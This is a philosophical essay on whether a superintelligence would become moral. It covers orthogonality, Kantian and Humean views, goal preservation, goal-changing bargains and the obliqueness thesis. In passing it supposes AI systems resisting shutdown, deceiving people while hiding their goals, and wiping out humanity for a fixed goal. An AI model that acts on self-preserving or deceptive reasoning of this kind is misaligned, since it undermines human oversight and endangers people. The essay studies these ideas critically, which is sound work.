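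Kant's two claims are compatible because he thought human beings have inclinations as well as reason. A purely rational being would follow the moral law automatically, but a person can understand it and still break it. He expected less of cleverness than of reason. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* he remarks that even a nation of devils could set up a working state, provided they were intelligent, since each would want laws that restrained the others. The devils would behave well only as long as the laws could restrain them, and the laws might not restrain a devil far more powerful than the rest.

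### What kind of moral truth would be enough?

The existence of moral truths may be easier to establish than people expect, but less useful. *Good as Usual*, a 2025 book by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, offers "a rather cheap way of establishing realism about value". *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) agrees that this kind of realism is easy to establish, or at least no harder to establish than realism about other high-level properties, but finds that it leaves out something realists wanted, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard called "to-be-doneness".

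A recession is real, though no single transaction amounts to one, and the cruelty of a prison might be real in the same way. A superintelligence could know about both without caring about either. The prison's cruelty would change the superintelligence's goals only if every mind that understood the cruelty saw it as a reason to do something about it.

Some moral truths might also hold only for certain kinds of creature. A reader of the forum essay suggests that morality is what being a social species feels like from the inside, and that ours would be different if we were more like lions or naked mole rats. If so, a machine could learn all the truths of human morality without being bound by any of them, as a zoologist can learn how lions treat each other's cubs without being bound to do the same.

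Constructivists try to explain the authority of moral truths without relying on facts independent of us. *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes them as holding that such truths depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. On this view, whether human morality would bind a superintelligence depends on how much follows from being a rational agent. Kantians think a great deal follows, and Humeans think very little does.

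### Would a more intelligent mind find the moral truths?

Recent realists make their best case by comparing ethics with mathematics. They argue that a machine capable of taking over the world would surely know calculus and that there are no married bachelors, neither of which is learned by observation. It would have a general ability to reason, and it would be odd if that ability worked everywhere except in ethics. Being able to imagine a brilliant machine that wants only paperclips doesn't make such a machine likely. We can also imagine a genius who is right about everything except evolution, yet nobody expects a superintelligence to reject evolution. Human history seems to offer a precedent, since evolution shaped our brains for reproduction and we used them to criticise some of the instincts it gave us.

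In the usual story of the paperclip maximiser, the AI masters human moral philosophy in order to deceive people but never uses it to question its own goal. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that this is possible but denies that it is "trivial".

The comparison with mathematics answers the objection that nobody could know moral facts because nobody can see or touch them, but it gives less support to the claim that a superintelligence would know them. A mind with the wrong morality might never run into the collapsed bridges or contradictions that expose mistakes in mathematics. If several moral systems are equally consistent and fit the same observations, better reasoning could simply make a mind more settled in whichever one it started nearest to. A moral realist can reply that reasoning also includes insight into which system is true. Perhaps it does, but that insight would be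 an extra ability, and a mind could become a much better planner without acquiring it.

Bostrom similarly replies that even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them is necessarily moved to act on them, a mind could be flawless at finding means to its ends while lacking "some faculty required for the full comprehension" of those facts. Someone blind from birth could likewise become the world's leading expert on light without knowing what red looks like. In ethics, the missing faculty might be the capacity to suffer. Oxford University Press's essay suggests something similar, that a superintelligence could reliably benefit creatures like us only if it understood "from the inside" what it is like to be distressed or to have one's goals thwarted.

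Realists answer that a sufficiently intelligent mind might work out that suffering is bad without ever feeling any, or might be curious enough about what other creatures report to give itself the ability to feel. Both are possible, but a machine that saw no use for this knowledge in making paperclips might never look for it.

Bostrom's reply is enough to defend the orthogonality thesis, which says only that such a mind could exist. The reply doesn't refute the forum essay's claim that a superintelligence would probably be moral. If the easiest way to build a very intelligent mind also gave it the faculty for moral knowledge, very intelligent minds without that faculty would be possible but rare.

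### Would believing it move the mind to act?

If a man said that eating meat is wrong, then ordered a steak without hesitation, shame or excuse, we would probably doubt that he meant it. Motivational internalists explain this by holding that sincerely judging an act right necessarily gives someone some motive to do it, and judging it wrong gives them some motive not to. Externalists think the motive comes from something else, such as a separate desire to be good, which most people have but a mind could lack.

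The standard objection to internalism is the amoralist, someone who knows what is right and wrong but doesn't care. A blackmailer might be able to explain why blackmail is wrong better than his victims can, and still feel no reluctance to do it. In *Perverse Reasons*, Orsi considers a stranger case, someone who is motivated to do an act by the thought that it is wrong. Saint Augustine writes in his *Confessions* that as a boy he stole pears he didn't want to eat, and enjoyed the theft because it was forbidden. If such people exist, a moral belief can motivate someone to act wrongly.

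Internalists often reply that the blackmailer doesn't really judge blackmail to be wrong, only that other people call it "wrong". This protects internalism, but makes it harder to argue that intelligence leads to moral judgement. A superintelligence would be very good at predicting what people will call wrong. If a genuine moral judgement requires more than that, it may require the concern for others that intelligence was supposed to produce.

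The forum essay gives another reply, that moral beliefs motivate people only to the extent that those people are rational. On this view, a "sufficiently rational" agent who believes an act is wrong will have some motive not to do it. The essay admits that this does not guarantee good behaviour, because other motives could outweigh this one. The agent's behaviour therefore depends heavily on how strong the motive is. A paperclip maximiser with a very weak motive not to kill might spare a person if killing him would yield one extra paperclip, but kill him if it would yield two.

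The essay also mentions a bolder claim, that judging an act wrong gives an ideally rational agent a decisive reason not to aim at it. This may well be true if "ideally rational" means responding correctly to moral reasons, but then we would need separate grounds for thinking a superintelligence would be ideally rational. Bostrom deliberately wrote his thesis about intelligence rather than rationality because some philosophers build this kind of requirement into the word "rational".

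### Deriving morality from agency

Some Kantians have tried to show that any being that acts is committed to morality. If they are right, it doesn't matter whether a machine has a moral faculty or a desire to be good, because it could not pursue even the goal of making paperclips without accepting that other agents have claims on it.

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth made one such attempt in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He starts with a person who acts for any purpose at all. She must think the purpose worth pursuing, or she wouldn't pursue it. She can't pursue any purpose without some freedom and well-being. At a minimum she has to be alive, and even someone who intends to kill himself must live long enough to do it. So she has to regard her freedom and well-being as necessary goods, and claim a right that others not take them away. Her only ground for this claim is that she has purposes.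 Everyone else with purposes has the same ground, so she contradicts herself unless she grants them the same right.

The early steps of Gewirth's argument are very close to instrumental convergence. A paperclip maximiser would agree that it needs to survive and to be free to act. The argument runs into trouble when Gewirth moves from needing something to having a right to it. A runner who wants to win a race needs her rivals to be slower than she is, but she doesn't think they have a duty to run slowly. She can admit that each of them needs her to be slower, and still try to beat them. A paperclip maximiser could likewise prevent people from interfering with it without thinking they have a duty not to interfere. If it never claims a right for itself, consistency doesn't require it to grant that right to others.

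In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard starts from the human ability to step back from an impulse. When I want to do something, I can ask whether wanting it is a reason to do it. To answer, I need some idea of who I am, such as a parent, teacher or citizen, that makes some actions worth doing and others not. These roles matter to me only because I am a human being who needs reasons to act. Korsgaard concludes that if I value anything, I have to value my own humanity.

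She acknowledges that this does not yet give me obligations to anyone else. To show that I have them, she argues that reasons are shared, as the meanings of words are. On her view, if I ask someone who is hurting me how he would like it, and he understands me, he has to recognise that my pain gives him a reason to stop. But a person can understand a reason without adopting it, just as the runner understands why her rivals want to win but does not slow down for them.

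Sharon Street, a philosopher in the Humean tradition, attacks the argument at an earlier point. She asks what it means to say that an agent "must" value her humanity. If this is true by definition, in the way that a parent must have children, then a being that doesn't value its humanity isn't an agent, but it has made no mistake. Otherwise, the statement is already a claim about what agents have reason to value, which is the kind of claim Korsgaard was supposed to derive.

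Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, raises a related objection by imagining a "shmagent", a creature very similar to an agent but without whatever aim is supposed to be essential to agency. When a Kantian explains that it cannot count as an agent without that aim, it replies that it is "perfectly happy being a shmagent". The rules of chess determine how a player may move a knight, but they don't give anyone a reason to play chess. Enoch thinks the rules of agency likewise have authority only over those who have some independent reason to be agents.

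The best-known answer is that nobody can decline to be an agent the way they can decline to play chess. *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (Ferrero 2009) points out that playing chess, or any other game, is already a way of being an agent. A chess player can stop and consider, from outside the game, whether chess is worth playing, but anyone considering whether to be an agent is already acting as one. Even a person deciding whether to commit suicide is weighing reasons. A shmagent that asks for a reason to be an agent is therefore taking part in the practice it says it doesn't care about.

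Others think this defence gives Enoch too much credit. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers on both sides misunderstand where the authority of agency's rules comes from, and so overestimate the objection. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if there is no reason to be an agent.

These replies may rescue the idea that agency has rules with real authority, but they don't show that a superintelligence would follow those rules. Ferrero's argument works against a shmagent that joins in the discussion, but a machine that made paperclips would not need to discuss anything. Ferrero takes agency to involve asking for and giving reasons. He grants that some beings can be completely indifferent to agency in this sense, and he leaves open whether anyone can derive moral rules from it.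 A superintelligence that did ask for and give reasons would be a better candidate for Korsgaard's argument, but she would still have to show that valuing itself commits it to valuing us.

### People who know everything and want the wrong thing

The realists' favourite example of a mistaken desire is Derek Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit rules out other mistakes. The man knows that the operation he has chosen for Tuesday will hurt far more than the one he could have had on Wednesday. He knows that he himself will feel the pain, and that Tuesdays are just part of a calendar. His preferences are clear, and he acts on them efficiently. Parfit argues that this man would be rational if rationality only meant pursuing one's desires consistently and with true beliefs, and that because he obviously isn't, rationality must involve something more.

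If the man is irrational, then a desire can be mistaken without involving any false belief about the world. That supports moral realism, or at least realism about reasons. But it doesn't show that greater intelligence would correct the mistake. The man Parfit describes knows all the relevant facts, reasons well, and still wants something absurd. Realists who use the example against the orthogonality thesis have to say that a much more intelligent man would see that Tuesdays don't matter, but this man already sees that Tuesdays are an arbitrary convention and doesn't care.

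Street, whose views led her to defend the man, argues that he seems irrational only because we haven't imagined him properly. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes two ways she fills in the details. The man might start caring about the pain at midnight and spend every Tuesday regretting his choice. He would then be less like one irrational person than like two people, one of whom lives from Wednesday to Monday and plots against the other, who lives on Tuesday. Or he might stay indifferent throughout Tuesday. Street calls this version Indy and imagines that a quirk of evolution lets him feel pain on Tuesdays with the detachment of a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. If he isn't really suffering, choosing Tuesday for an operation makes sense.

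*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* replies with a test. Indy must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, but he is told that on Tuesday a machine will convince him that it is Wednesday, so his usual detachment won't help. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays; he just didn't usually suffer on them. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as ever. The test seems to work against Indy, but it relies on our intuition that choosing Tuesday is irrational, which Street disputes.

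Gibbard invented a more disturbing figure, the ideally coherent Caligula, whose highest aim is to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs, his desires don't conflict, and further reflection would not change his mind. Street thinks people's reasons come from what they already value, once they have made their values consistent. She therefore accepts that this Caligula would have good reason to torture people. She makes this easier to accept by stressing how different he would be from any actual human, including the Roman emperor. The rest of us would also have every reason to stop him.

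Parfit would say that Caligula has overwhelming reason not to torture anyone and fails to respond to it. This deep disagreement about ethics makes no difference to how Caligula behaves. Both views allow for a clever, well-informed person who wants only to hurt others. Only a Kantian such as Korsgaard has grounds to say that he couldn't exist, because in her view he must value his own humanity, and he can't consistently do that while treating other people's humanity as worthless. If he is possible, consistency and knowledge of the ordinary facts do not guarantee good ends, whether or not moral realism is true.

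Parfit hoped that people would largely agree about ethics if they could think about it in ideal conditions. But his hope was about human beings, who already have much in common.

### The pebble-sorters

Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) makes the same point about a whole civilisation. It is a parable about a species that cares above all about putting pebbles into correct heaps, and that eats, mates and trades only so that it can sort more pebbles. None of the pebble-sorters can say what makes a heap correct, but the reader can work out that the number of pebbles has to be prime. An ancient leader proclaimed a heap of 91 correct, and his followers built many more. Centuries later, the best-educated pebble-sorters came to feel that 91 (7 times 13) was wrong. Countries also fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. It ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 beside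 a heap of 19, which multiply to 1,957, and even the losing side was persuaded.

The pebble-sorters are now about to build a superintelligence. A few relativists warn that it might prefer heaps of 8. Most people find this ridiculous, since something with a brain the size of a planet would obviously see that 8 is incorrect. History and biology both support them. Wiser generations have built better heaps, their closest animal relatives make heaps of only 2 or 3, with the occasional foolish 9, and fish make none.

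The pebble-sorters are right that their smarter members make better heaps and that there is a fact about which heaps are correct. But they wrongly assume that any mind that knows the facts about prime numbers will care about them. We know that 91 is not prime, yet we feel no urge to scatter heaps of 91 pebbles. The parable is therefore a good answer to the argument that a superintelligence will behave better still because wiser people and societies have behaved better. That trend could depend on a concern that all those people shared and that a machine might lack.

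Yudkowsky's parable doesn't show that moral realism is false. A realist will say that cruelty, unlike a heap of 91 pebbles, gives every mind a reason to object. Facts about heaps plainly don't give every mind such a reason, so the parable shows only what would follow if moral facts didn't either.

One reader pointed out that a superintelligence would quickly realise the pebble-sorters were talking about primes, even if they hadn't. If they had asked it to make correct heaps and it wanted to do what they meant, it would never make a heap of 8. Its intelligence would then lead to better results, and it could even correct errors its makers had shared for centuries. The same may be true of a machine that already wants to do what is right but isn't sure what that is. It would treat ethics as something to investigate, and the more intelligent it was, the better it would be at investigating. But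 its wish to do right would have to come from somewhere other than its intelligence.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In 1997, when he was a teenager, Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to be moral without any help, much as the pebble-sorters in his parable do. He also had an argument that building one was the right thing to do, which he describes in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*.

Suppose there is some probability $p$ that something in life really matters, and let $V(a)$ be how good an action $a$ would be in that case. If nothing matters, every action has a value of zero. The expected value of an action is then:

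$$p \cdot V(a) + (1 - p) \cdot 0 = p \cdot V(a)$$

The young Yudkowsky reasoned that we should act as if something matters, because the possibility that nothing does gives us no reason to choose one action over another. People had argued for thousands of years about what matters, which suggested to him that the problem was too hard for humans and that we needed a superintelligence to solve it. If someone objected that the machine might wipe us out, he would answer that either wiping us out would be right, or nothing was right, in which case there was nothing wrong with building the machine.

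This leaves out the possibility that some things matter but the machine doesn't care about them. Yudkowsky later realised that he had been thinking of "should" as a kind of force that would compel any mind that discovered it. He had also assumed, without noticing, that whatever could compel any mind must be what people mean by "right".

Yudkowsky abandoned the view gradually. By 2001 he was recommending that engineers design AI to be friendly, but only as a precaution. The decisive moment, according to his *My Naturalistic Awakening*, came while he was trying to write a science fiction story about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes. The effect had no mind and had not evolved, yet it steered events towards a narrow range of results, as human intelligence and natural selection do. He began to think of intelligence as the same kind of process, one that, like the dam program, would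 steer the future elsewhere if someone changed how it scored outcomes. He looked again at the AI he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing, turning everything it could reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

Yudkowsky's story is a useful warning about how easily a clever person can overlook an assumption, but as an argument it depends on defining intelligence instrumentally. He observes that if one pictures a mind as a process that merely steers the future, it no longer makes sense to talk of it judging between goals or realising that its goals are not what its programmers meant. A critic could answer that this is a reason to doubt the picture. One reader objected that not every mind works by maximising a fixed score, and Yudkowsky agreed that human minds don't. He had discovered that one possible kind of superintelligence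 could be aimed at anything.

### What Humeans and Kantians expect of a superintelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers connected this old dispute to AI in 2010, when he analyzed what might happen if machines designed more intelligent machines, which designed still more intelligent ones, and so on. If Hume is right, such machines could have any values, however intelligent and rational they were. The values of the first machines would then matter a great deal, since later ones might inherit them. Chalmers says that if a machine valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, we could not expect to survive in the long run.

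If Kant is right, some values are more rational than others, and a fully rational machine would be fully moral. If intelligence and rationality also increase together, an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion". The resulting machines would be "supermoral as well as superintelligent", and presumably kind to us. But they would also be harder to control, because they might judge the values we gave their predecessors to be irrational and reject them.

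Chalmers sees two ways for the Kantian prediction to fail even if Kant was right about rationality. Greater intelligence might not bring greater rationality. Or the rationality that Kant had in mind might already include morality, in which case machines could become much more intelligent without acquiring that kind of rationality. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. He also notes that discussions of AI tend to assume a design that separates values from reasoning, and that it isn't obvious that humans have this design or that every AI would.

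A superintelligence that discovered the correct values might not be friendly to us, so planning as if Hume were right may not be safe. Oxford University Press's essay calls the assumption that it would be friendly "illicitly anthropocentric". A superintelligence trying to understand the universe might discover a God or a cosmic purpose to which human beings are irrelevant. It might then set us aside, perhaps with regret, even if people had carefully designed it to be friendly. Trying to make machines friendly could even backfire. A reliably friendly machine would have to be a rational agent that understood our lives, and if Kant is right, a rational agent is the kind of mind that might reason its way to other values.

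The worry doesn't depend on a cosmic purpose, for which the essay gives no evidence. Suppose a superintelligence correctly concluded that an animal's pain matters as much as equal pain in a human. It might side with the billions of farm animals against the people who eat them. That would show regard for the interests of others, but many people would hate the result.

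## Would a mind change its goals as it became more intelligent?

Followers of Hume disagree with followers of Kant about whether reason can determine what a mind should want. Even if it can't, a mind's goals could change as it became more intelligent. Children drop most of their early ambitions as they learn about the world, and a superintelligence with a foolish goal might do the same.

The standard argument against this appeals to goal preservation, an agent's reason to keep its present final goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a machine that wants paperclips and wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To decide, it needs some standard of what makes a goal better. It hasn't switched yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips. If it cared about ecosystems it would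 make fewer of them, so it keeps its goal. In symbols, an agent whose present utility function is $U_1$ will adopt a new one, $U_2$, only if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,U_1 \mid \text{adopt } U_2\,] > \mathbb{E}[\,U_1 \mid \text{keep } U_1\,]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the value the agent expects. Both sides use $U_1$ to score the results, so it makes no difference how good the new goal looks by its own standard. Greater intelligence helps the agent to estimate both sides accurately, but doesn't give it another way to score them.

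Bostrom thinks that for software, preserving its goals could matter even more than surviving. A program that can copy itself has little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as some copy keeps pursuing the goal.

Bostrom also lists exceptions. If others can read an agent's goals, it may adopt a new one to win their trust, for example by coming to value keeping its word for its own sake. It may also change its goals to please or frustrate others who care what its goals are. It may have a goal about its own goals, like someone who wants to become more compassionate. And if part of its goal takes up a lot of memory and will probably never affect a decision, it may delete that part. Bostrom observes that humans often let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. For example, someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting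 to love the child when it arrives.

### Bargains that change goals

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* develops the exception about trust. It argues that an agent will usually rewrite its goals only if it cares how others treat it, they can at least partly see its goals, and it expects the change to serve its existing goals.

The paper opens with a story in which a change of goals turns out well for us. A machine that wants only paperclips realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but they would know that it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its goals to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, and later gives a third of the weight to the rest of humanity. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants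 to.

In another example, the same kind of bargaining leaves a paperclip maximiser with a goal that counts paperclips as bad. It forms an alliance with a thumbtack maximiser, and to make the alliance binding, each adopts a new goal that gives half its weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. They then meet a powerful third machine whose goal counts thumbtacks as good and paperclips as bad. It threatens war unless they adopt its goal, and they agree.

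Invented figures show how each step could look like a gain. Suppose the paperclip maximiser expects 10 billion paperclips if it works alone and 30 billion if it joins the alliance, so it joins. A war with the third machine would then leave 5 billion paperclips and 5 billion thumbtacks, which scores 5 under the half-and-half goal. Surrender would bring 100 billion thumbtacks and no paperclips, which scores 50. The machine surrenders and now hates paperclips, the only thing it originally wanted. It could have protected itself by accepting the first change only with a clause forbidding any later change that would be a loss under its original goal, but the clause would also have made it a less trustworthy ally.

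The paper counts such cases as violations of orthogonality, because an agent's intelligence would partly determine how it rewrites its goals. It predicts that an agent far stronger than all others would keep its original goals, since it wouldn't need anyone's trust. If machines instead competed so fiercely that a small disadvantage meant death, they might give up nearly everything they had wanted and converge on almost the same goal, one suited to survival.

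Whether bargaining makes a machine kinder therefore depends on who it has to bargain with. In the opening story, the machine came to care about people because they could switch it off. This is a reason to want machines to need our trust while their goals can still change, but it gives us no reason to expect kindness from a machine that starts out much more powerful than we are.

### Would a general mind question its goal?

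Müller and Cannon doubt that a mind with general intelligence would stay loyal to a bad goal. They argue that the case for AI catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses, and they base this on what people do when they step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it and let the child win, or may stop playing because something more important has come up. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, but a general has to keep asking what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war.

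Müller and Cannon argue that a dangerous machine would need to be more like the general. An ordinary chess program can't threaten anyone, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it would win more often if there were no people. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and list thoughts it might have. People who fear such a machine expect it to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent. They don't expect it to conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon object that the line between the thoughts it would and wouldn't have "seems to be arbitrary".

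Müller and Cannon consider four ways to defend that position: intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals, they can but wouldn't, they would reflect but never revise their goals, or they would revise them but fail to act on the new ones. They reject all four defenses because people sometimes do reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since by definition it could do any kind of thinking that we can. He also agrees that it would act on whatever goals it ended up with, because AI theory defines a machine's goal as what it acts to achieve. He thinks it is an open question whether it would often choose to reflect on its final goals, and that this may depend on its design. He disagrees that reflection would lead it to revise them, arguing that it would judge any new goal by its present one and would nearly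 always keep the one it had.

His exception is the kind of bargain Bostrom had in mind. A more powerful AI whose goal is to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the same goal. The captor threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find if the maximiser refuses, but promises to build and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden, if it obeys. The maximiser changes its goal because it calculates that doing so will lead to more paperclips.

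Häggström also answers the list of thoughts, arguing that a superintelligence could consider any idea we can but wouldn't accept them all. Intelligence includes the ability to reject false propositions, so becoming more intelligent makes one less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. One thought on the list is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. Häggström says that for a machine that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If the killings wouldn't affect its results, the statement is false, and a superintelligence would see that.

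The general point is right, but this use of it is hasty, because Müller and Cannon meant the thought as a moral claim, and a machine that took it as a remark about Go would have misunderstood them. Häggström gives a better answer by taking the words to mean something independent of the machine's goal, such as a fall in the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. The machine could then accept that killing everyone would have that effect and still see no reason to care. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung makes clear that an opponent of orthogonality has to show that moral knowledge constrains a system's final goals.

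Häggström's argument is stronger on the main point, and even the chess example supports it. The adult lets the child win because she already cares about the child, so she is judging one of her goals by another. Likewise, when we change our minds about what to do with our lives, we usually have many other concerns to draw on. A machine that cared only about Go would have no second goal to appeal to.

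His reply is weaker against a machine whose goals were as numerous and loosely held as ours. Reflection might change such a machine a great deal, and the word "superintelligence" doesn't rule this out. Häggström suggests that human flexibility may be a symptom of confusion about what we want, and that a paperclip maximiser would be more resolute. His closest human parallel is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. But many addicts wish they didn't want the drug, so an addict is a poor example of a mind that is clear about what it wants.

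Häggström admits that his argument is somewhat circular too. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if the machine changed its goal for that reason, making paperclips had never been its final goal. Its real goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer assumes that a mind can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what he is trying to defend.

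Moral realism could make the assumption false, but only if any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover the moral truths and feel compelled to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, but he grants that it would defeat most of his argument. Even then, if the moral truth were that only pleasure matters, a superintelligence would have reason to turn all available matter, including us, into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom once suggested a compromise in which it would leave us the Milky Way.

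### Goals that a mind has to work out

Petersen (2016) argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* that a real paperclip maximiser, unlike the one in these arguments, wouldn't know exactly what it wanted. "Maximise paperclips" doesn't settle whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that will never hold paper because the machine has used up all the paper and people. Programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal was.

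Petersen's *Machines learning values* (2020) lists three philosophical problems with teaching values to machines, starting with what it calls "Hume's dilemma". If a machine corrects its goal by some standard, meeting that standard seems to have been its real goal all along. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything.

Petersen's solution is that a mind can try to make its beliefs, plans and half-specified goals cohere, without treating any of them as untouchable. If one part of its goal requires paperclips shorter than 20 nanometres and another part forbids them, the mind has to revise at least one part, using its other beliefs and goals to help decide which. Petersen compares this with Ebenezer Scrooge, who comes to value good cheer over money. Even if we say that Scrooge always wanted happiness and has found a better way to get it, "happiness"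 is so vague that working out what it consists of is hardly different from choosing a new goal.

Petersen then tries to derive ethics from coherence. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves, or it will keep undoing its own plans. For software that can split and copy itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant that carries on the same project, so the machine will treat its successors' goals as continuous with its own. By the same reasoning, it should do this with the goals of its predecessors, including the people who designed it. The designers wanted paperclips for holding paper, so it will make useful ones. And since their goals were connected to other people's, it will end up looking for the most coherent combination of everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is very close to ethical reasoning.

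The weakest step is the appeal to what the designers meant. A machine can know why people built it without adopting their reasons. Natural selection shaped human desires around reproduction, yet people who understand this still use contraception. The step would work for a machine that already wanted to do what its designers meant, but that machine would have had a fairly good goal from the start.

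Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, because his argument needs several claims to all be true. For example, six independent claims that each had an 82% chance of being true would have about a 30% chance of all being true. He also allows for an exception, in which engineers specify a paperclip so exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, that the machine has nothing to learn. In that case, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble".

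Totschnig (2020) argues in *Fully Autonomous AI* that no goal can be specified so exactly that it would never need reinterpreting. Since 1983 scientists have defined the metre as the distance light travels through a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. The meanings of "light", "vacuum" and "second" depend on current physics, so if physics changed enough, a machine whose instructions relied on this definition would have to reinterpret them. We would face the same problem if we inherited an order to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things released. We could report that it doesn't exist, or try to work out what the chemists would have wanted if they had known about oxygen. Nobody can predict how a superintelligence would settle such questions, so its behaviour might change completely even if the wording of its goal stayed the same.

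Totschnig also makes the bolder claim that a machine with general intelligence would pursue only goals that served values it recognised, because it would understand that a goal has authority only if it serves some value. He concludes that we needn't fear a paperclip maximiser, but also that we can't hope to keep a superhuman AI under our control.

The view that a mind could keep a harmful goal as it became more intelligent has better support than the view that it would choose a good one. If every goal needed a value behind it, that value would seem to need another behind it, and the series has to end somewhere. A woman who saves up to visit her sister wants her sister's company and doesn't need a further reason. A machine could want paperclips in the same way. Even if it did choose its own values, the argument doesn't rule out values that are as bad for us as wanting paperclips.

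### The obliqueness thesis

A mind that revises its goals might keep revising them until it reached goals it had no reason to change. Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, asks how many such goals there are. If the orthogonality thesis is true, almost any goal could be one. If the Tall Order is true, there may be only one, the goal that morality prescribes. There could also be a moderate number, in which case engineers would need to give a machine initial goals close enough to a good stable goal that they would drift to it.

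The diagonality thesis, inspired by an image of Nick Land's, is that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. The obliqueness thesis, which dates from 2024, is that greater intelligence changes values without making them all converge, which contradicts both diagonality and strong orthogonality. On this view, we can't neatly divide a mind into beliefs that improve with thought and values that thought doesn't change.

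One argument for the obliqueness thesis starts from the limits of real minds. An ideally rational agent has consistent probabilities and preferences, but in a complicated world the calculations this requires are far too large for any actual mind. Less intelligent minds have to use rougher preferences, which can conflict. Suppose a man will pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for an apple. A trader can take his three pennies, give him back the apple he started with, and begin again. A more intelligent man would notice and change his preferences. Great intelligence is therefore awkward to combine with chaotic values, as is very little intelligence with perfectly consistent ones, whereas strong orthogonality implies that neither combination should be harder than any other.

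This is a sound objection to the strong thesis, but the pressure affects only how consistent a mind's values are. A mind that wants only paperclips can be perfectly consistent. Bostrom also points out that an agent that doesn't expect to meet such traders may have little reason to make its beliefs and preferences consistent, since doing so takes effort.

Defenders of obliqueness use logical induction as a model of how values might change. This algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or refuted. It works like a betting market whose traders are computer programs, and it adjusts the odds as proofs come in. Some statements can never be proved or refuted from the axioms. The algorithm keeps adjusting its probabilities for these statements to fit its other beliefs, but they can settle at many different levels. Similarly, reflection might change the values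 of every mind but lead different minds to different conclusions.

Another argument resembles Totschnig's point about phlogiston. We express our values in concepts that we sometimes discard as science improves. A man might think that he will survive an operation only if he keeps the same atoms, then learn that identical carbon atoms can't be told apart. He now needs a new account of what it means to survive. Even "paperclip" may be a natural category only for minds at roughly our level, and an awkward one for a mind that thinks in terms of fundamental physics. Researchers have looked for a general method of translating old values into new concepts, but defenders of obliqueness find the results unsatisfying. Still, a translation can work without being elegant, since people who learn that their friends are made of atoms generally go on caring about them.

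The most technical argument is that beliefs and utilities are partly interchangeable. Suppose Anna and Ben are farmers who must each plant either rice or wheat. The table shows how likely each of them thinks a wet or dry season is, and how much they value each result.

| Season | Anna's probability | Anna's utility for rice | Anna's utility for wheat | Ben's probability | Ben's utility for rice | Ben's utility for wheat |
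|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 50% | 8 | 3 | 80% | 2 | 0.75 |
| Dry | 50% | 2 | 6 | 20% | 2 | 6 |
| Expected utility | | 5 | 4.5 | | 2 | 1.8 |

Compared with Anna, Ben gives a wet season four times the odds but cares only a quarter as much about what happens in one. These differences cancel out. His expected utilities are exactly 0.4 times hers, so both of them plant rice, and they would also agree about any other crop whose utilities followed the same pattern. In general, we can multiply the probability of each state $s$ by any positive number $k(s)$ and divide the utilities in that state by the same number:

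$$P'(s) = \frac{k(s)\,P(s)}{Z}, \qquad U'(a,s) = \frac{U(a,s)}{k(s)}, \qquad \sum_s P'(s)\,U'(a,s) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

Here $a$ is an action, such as planting rice, and $Z$ is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Every action's score changes by the same factor, so the best action stays the same.

So nobody could tell from these choices alone what each farmer believed and valued. Defenders of obliqueness go further and argue that hardly anyone thinks beliefs are independent of intelligence, so if we can redescribe part of what a mind wants as part of what it believes, its wants probably aren't independent of intelligence either.

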